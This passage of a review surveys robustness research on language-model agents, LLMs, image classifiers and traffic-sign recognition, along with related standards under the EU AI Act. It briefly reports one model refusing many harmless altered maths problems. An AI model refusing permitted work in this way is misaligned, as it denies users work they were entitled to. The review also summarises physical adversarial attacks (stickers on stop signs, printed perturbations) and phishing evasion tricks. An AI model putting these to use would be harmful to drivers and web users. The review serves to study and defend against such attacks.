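In *AgentHijack*, Sun, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested nine language-model agents that use a computer by looking at the screen, clicking and typing. They ran 369 desktop tasks under each of nine common disturbances, for 3,321 tasks in total. The disturbances were pop-ups, a changed screen resolution, stray marks, subtitles, overlapping windows, an accidental click, a minimised window, a lost network connection and a login request.

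| Agent | Undisturbed | Average of nine disturbances | Pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 24.2% | 18.1% | 10.3% |
| UI-TARS-72B-DPO | 22.4% | 16.4% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 11.0% | 7.1% | 1.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.1% | 5.6% | 5.2% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 3.5% | 1.4% |

(Sun and colleagues' averages are slightly higher because they include the undisturbed runs.) The two UI-TARS agents, trained specifically for computer use, succeeded about a quarter less often. Agents clicked on pop-ups that didn't cover anything they needed, and when a window closed by accident, they attributed it to their own last action.

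These agents used models from 2024 and 2025 and had only ten steps per task by default, so the scores are weak evidence of how current agents would perform. Some disturbances also change the right behaviour. If a login screen requires a password that the agent doesn't have, the agent should probably stop and report the problem, but the benchmark counts any unfinished task as a failure.

Sun and colleagues use "adversarial robustness" differently from research on images, to mean how an agent responds to risky tasks, such as requests that involve illegal behaviour or leaks of private data. Testing this doesn't require a search for a small perturbation, so the scores aren't comparable with accuracy under attack.

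### Larger models and reasoning

Larger models are usually more stable, but the advantage depends heavily on the kind of change. In the *Brittlebench* results, Llama 3.3 70B lost 15 fewer points than Llama 3.1 8B from padding but only two fewer from word-level changes. In *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, larger models lost less accuracy on French text, but the probabilities they gave to their answers weren't necessarily more reliable. The largest decision model that Liu and colleagues tested, with 27 billion parameters, lost only about three fewer points from reordering than one with 2.2 billion.

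The effects of reasoning vary more. Reasoning made GPT-4.1 mini more accurate and less sensitive to the order of the options. Step-by-step reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.5's average loss due to word-level changes only from 2.79 to 2.38 points. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, high reasoning increased GPT-5.4's loss due to wrong keys from 9.3 to 14.7 points. That comparison used 400 questions, and the two accuracies under noise differ by about two standard errors, so it is only moderate evidence that reasoning does harm.

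Strong reasoning models can cope with much larger changes if the text still contains everything they need, but reasoning cannot recover a digit that a typing error has replaced. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) rewrote competition maths problems in 13 reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to undo each one. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro remained largely accurate, while the average accuracy of open reasoning models fell by up to 54%. Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the altered problems.

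### Comparison with images

The gap between average and worst-case accuracy also appears in text, as the option-order tests show. In text, too, protection against one kind of change may not extend to another. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports that training search and reward models on word swaps made them more robust to other swaps, but that protection often transferred poorly between swaps and attacks that insert extra text.

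Adversarial training seems less likely to reduce accuracy on unaltered inputs for language models than for image classifiers, which nearly always lose some. In the same experiments, many of the training methods improved average performance on unaltered text.

The geometric explanation for image attacks, that many tiny changes add up, doesn't transfer directly to text, because text can't be changed by tiny amounts. An attacker could still combine many individually harmless edits, but each one visibly replaces one word or character with another.

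Some guarantees are easier to obtain for text. Liu and colleagues modified a decision model to process each option as a separate branch, so it cannot use the order of the options. Its answer is therefore the same under every ordering by design, without any search or sampling. Making this change to an already trained model lowered average accuracy by 1.1 points, while a model trained with it from the start lost no accuracy. The method works because one can state exactly which changes should make no difference, but nobody has a comparable definition for all the rewordings that preserve a meaning.

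## Observation of systems in use and the tests that standards ask for

In a laboratory test, a researcher chooses the perturbation and feeds it directly into the model. A deployed system receives its inputs through a camera or an upload form, and attackers with limited access or changes in the weather can alter them. Surveys, incident records and demonstrations with physical objects give some idea of which perturbations deployed systems encounter.

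### Printed photographs

An attacker who can't edit a camera's output has to change something in front of the lens. Printing, lighting and the camera then alter the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether the perturbation still causes errors after these changes. They computed perturbations with full access to an ImageNet network, printed clean and altered images on an office printer, and photographed the pages with a phone in normal indoor light. They ran the network on the cropped photos. Each row of the table covers about 100 randomly chosen images and gives the network's accuracy.

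| Attack and ℓ∞ budget | Clean, printed | Altered, fed in directly | Altered, printed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, 16/255 | 79.8% | 36.3% | 36.4% |
| One step, 8/255 | 70.6% | 30.4% | 49.0% |
| Many steps, 16/255 | 71.1% | 1.0% | 60.0% |
| Many steps, 8/255 | 76.5% | 0.0% | 69.6% |

The many-step attack, which aims at the class that the network considers least likely, reduced accuracy the most on screen and the least on paper. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that it relies on finely tuned patterns, which printing and photographing destroy. The network misclassified 64% of the printed images in the first row, but the clean column shows that it would have misclassified about 20% without any attack. With so few photographs, the gaps of 7 and 11 points in the last two rows could be partly chance.

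The perturbations that survived printing did so even though the attacks weren't designed for it. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with a newer phone and budgets from 2/255 to 16/255. Ordinary one-step and PGD perturbations no longer worked after printing. But when the attack computed its loss from the network's predictions on the printed and photographed version, accuracy fell to zero in many cases. Printing therefore protects a model mainly against attacks that don't account for it.

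### Altered road signs

Eykholt and colleagues, in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2017), altered stop signs so that a network would read them as a particular speed limit. Their attack averages the loss over many views of the sign, so the same alteration works from different distances and angles. It also favours colours that a printer can reproduce. In one version they printed a whole new sign with faint changes, and in others they put stickers on a real sign. The stickers change some pixels too much to fit within any small ℓ∞ budget, but they escape suspicion because they look like graffiti or art.

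The researchers photographed each sign from 15 positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. They also filmed some of the signs from a car moving at up to 20 miles per hour and classified every tenth frame. The table gives the share of images that the network classified as the intended speed limit.

| Alteration | Network trained on | Fixed positions | From the car |
|---|---|---|---|
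| Poster with faint changes | US signs | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti stickers | US signs | 66.7% | not tested |
| Abstract-art stickers | US signs | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract-art stickers | mostly German signs | 80% | 87.5% |

The attackers had full access to two small networks and cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it, whereas a car has to find the sign first. With partly random crops, the abstract-art stickers made the first network report the intended speed limit in 70% of images and the second in 60%. The networks also misclassified nearly all the remaining images.

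### Tests on commercial cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered signs consistently fooled one commercial sign-reading system in real driving conditions. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) got a much weaker result in a broader test, described in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four recent cars, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the US, and tried to stop the cars from detecting signs. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed stickers to fool two publicly available kinds of sign detector and hoped the stickers would also fool the cars. They recreated three published attacks, including Eykholt's, and drove past the signs at 5 miles per hour on a sunny rooftop car park.

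The team tested 30 combinations of attack, substitute detector, car and sign, running each three times. The car recognised the sign every time in 28 combinations and missed it every time in the other two, which both involved stop signs and the same car. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% that the original papers reported for transfer between academic models.

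Three runs of a single combination are too few to rule out a high success rate, since three failures in a row are compatible with a true rate as high as 63%. But 84 failures across 28 combinations make a high average success rate very unlikely, at least for these attacks in good light.

Wang and colleagues attribute part of the difference to memory. Three of the four cars remembered a sign after seeing it for one second, and still remembered it a minute after the researchers had hidden it. An attacker who wants to hide a sign must therefore succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. Suppose there are ten such moments and the attack works independently at each with probability 0.9. The car misses the sign with probability

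$$0.9^{10}\approx 0.35$$

If a car remembers the signs it has detected, an attacker can more easily make it register a fake one, because a single success is enough. If each moment offers an independent 10% chance, the probability of at least one success over ten moments is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.65. The same memory makes a real sign harder to hide.

This can't be the main reason the results differed between cars. The car that missed the stop signs was one of the three with a memory, and the one car without a memory for stop signs resisted every attack. Differences between the detectors probably mattered more.

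Other work also finds that errors in one component do not always change what the vehicle does. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites attacks that made a detector miss more than 70% of objects but had no effect once tracking, planning and control were included. It also cites, however, an attack in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could react. A model's accuracy under attack is therefore a poor guide to how the whole vehicle will behave.

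### What attackers are known to do

Researchers produced all of these attacks. To find out what real attackers do, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, 2022) first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection that then held over 1,600 reports of AI failures. The keyword "evasion" returned two results and "adversarial machine learning" six.

They then examined a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords. In July 2022 the detector was unsure about 9,174 pages that imitated the most frequently targeted sites. Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The tricks on these pages were simple:

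| Trick | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurred logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Stretched logo | 11 |

Some pages used more than one trick, and the table omits five tricks that were each found on 12 pages or fewer. Phishers have used blurring and cropping to confuse text-reading software for decades, and neither requires computing a gradient. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that attackers choose simple methods because they work. They acknowledge that they can't prove how any one page was made, since a change based on an educated guess can look like a computed perturbation.

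The sample is also limited to pages about which the detector was uncertain. A successful adversarial example might make the detector confident that a page is harmless, and the analysts would never have seen that page.

Attackers also have less access than most experiments assume. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry. Only 4.1% described a system that gave outsiders both the model and the ability to submit inputs, as a white-box attack requires. Including systems that keep the model private but let outsiders submit inputs raises the share to 34.6%. Most of the attacks they considered need between 100 and 1,000 queries, but only 4.8% of respondents reported a query limit in that range. However, about 24% allowed more than 1,000 queries or set no limit, which leaves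 their systems open to these attacks.

Even a system that accepts queries may be hard to probe. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defences, which check for automated behaviour and suspicious accounts before they examine a post's content. Someone who sends thousands of slightly altered images will probably be blocked at the first stage, and won't learn which stage blocked them.

More recent papers mostly repeat the argument without adding records of attacks. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detection software, repeats the point from earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues that there is no concrete evidence of a real intruder using gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could instead try random changes and keep whichever works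 best. The absence of gradients is therefore some evidence about attackers' methods, but much weaker evidence that a system is safe from attack.

### Why few incidents do not prove few attacks

An incident reaches a public database only if someone notices the failure, recognises it as an attack, reports it and describes it in words that a later search will find. Evasion is easy to miss because a scanner that passes a malicious file records it as harmless, and an investigator who later finds the damage may never ask why the scanner passed the file. Companies also have commercial reasons to keep such failures private. Readers therefore can't tell from the database whether eight search results represent eight attacks or many thousands.

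Records can also overstate the threat. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In some, academics had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it.

The phishing pages are better evidence than either database, because the researchers examined inputs from a known system over a known period. They show that attackers alter images to evade classifiers and that crude alterations sometimes succeed. They don't show how the detector would respond to perturbations nobody has tried on it yet. Attackers' habits may also change, since blocking the crude alterations would make computed perturbations relatively more attractive.

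### Bad weather, darkness and failed cameras

Nobody tries to hide accidental perturbations, but their effects are still hard to measure in use. An accident investigation can establish that a camera faced the sun before a crash, but working out how dangerous glare is also requires knowing how often the same cars drove through glare safely. If a third of a fleet's crashes happened in glare and glare made up 2% of driving time, the crash rate in glare was nearly 25 times the rate at other times. If glare made up a third of driving time, the two rates were the same. Even a high crash rate in glare doesn't by itself show that the model was at fault, because the sun also dazzles human drivers.

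Simulation avoids these problems by adding damage to images whose contents are known, but that damage may be unrealistic. In Yang and colleagues' comparison on street scenes, most of a training method's gain on simulated corruptions disappeared on real ones. Scores on simulated damage can help testers choose which conditions to test on the road, but they are weak evidence of error rates there.

Tests on single images also leave out a vehicle's other sources of information. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *RESBev*, studied systems that combine images from six cameras into an overhead map of the surroundings. In one test with simulated noise, a system that used only the current images scored 15.5 out of 100 for overlap with the correct map, while a version that ignored them and predicted the map from the previous moment and the car's own motion scored 30.1. A brief failure may therefore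 do less harm than a test on single images suggests. This reasoning doesn't apply to dirt that stays on a lens, because the dirt affects the earlier images too. Zhuo and colleagues also simulate fog, snow, darkness, lost frames and failed cameras, but they don't measure how often real cars meet these conditions.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in education, employment or law enforcement. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) summarises its Article 15, which requires these systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Developers of systems that keep learning after sale must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later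 training. Article 15 covers deliberate attacks, including adversarial examples, under cybersecurity and accidental faults under robustness, so a system could meet one requirement and fail the other.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. Leaseurope, a European trade association, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* explains that legislators wanted the necessary standards to be ready first.

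Those standards matter because the Act sets no maximum size for input changes, no metric and no pass mark. A developer could truthfully report that PRBench's ordinary ResNet-18 keeps nearly all its correct answers under mild random noise, or that AutoAttack reduces its accuracy to zero. Article 15 doesn't specify which figure determines whether the model's robustness is "appropriate".

### ISO/IEC 24029 and the case for narrower standards

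By the time of *Lost in Vagueness*, the EU had adopted only one international standards document on robustness, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of methods for assessing neural networks. It divides these methods into three groups. Statistical methods measure performance on a set of test inputs, as corruption tests do. Formal methods prove that a property holds for every input in a stated range, as certificates do. Empirical methods rely on trials in realistic conditions and on expert judgement.

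Tamponi and colleagues find the document too general for developers to act on. The document defines robustness as the ability to maintain a level of performance under any circumstances. Read literally, this definition is too strict for any useful system to meet, yet the classifier that answers "frog" to every image meets it easily. The document also covers only neural networks, and copyright restricts access to it. A later part of the series should add tests and metrics, but Tamponi and colleagues doubt that one extension can cover every use.

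One proposal is that developers first state which aspect of performance must stay stable and which changes it must withstand. The answers depend on the use, the data and the type of model. A filter that selects videos for children should above all keep harmful ones out, even if it also rejects some good ones, and a shop may accept false alarms from a system that catches most thieves. A self-driving car needs protection from adversarial attacks, but a model that forecasts the spread of a virus may not.

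General standards would then define shared terms, and separate standards for each field would name the relevant risks and tests. A public repository would collect benchmarks and methods, and developers could add to it as threats change. This arrangement would make it harder to choose a test that makes a system look better than it is. But writing standards for each field would add work, and legislators have already postponed the Act to wait for the general ones. Developers also have an interest in lenient tests, so someone independent would need to review the tests they propose.

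The Act also requires developers to monitor their systems after release. Monitoring could reveal that hospital scanners produce a kind of blur that no benchmark contains, which later tests could include. Monitoring can't replace those tests, because a system may run for years without encountering a perturbation that makes it fail.

Developers will also need working software for the tests. Owotogbe and colleagues found 28 open-source tools for testing robustness and checked them in January 2026. Only five had any code changes in the previous 180 days, and the typical tool became inactive after about 3.4 years. CleverHans, an early and popular library of attacks, was inactive. A model that passes an old tool's attacks may fail against newer attacks, even if the tool still runs correctly.
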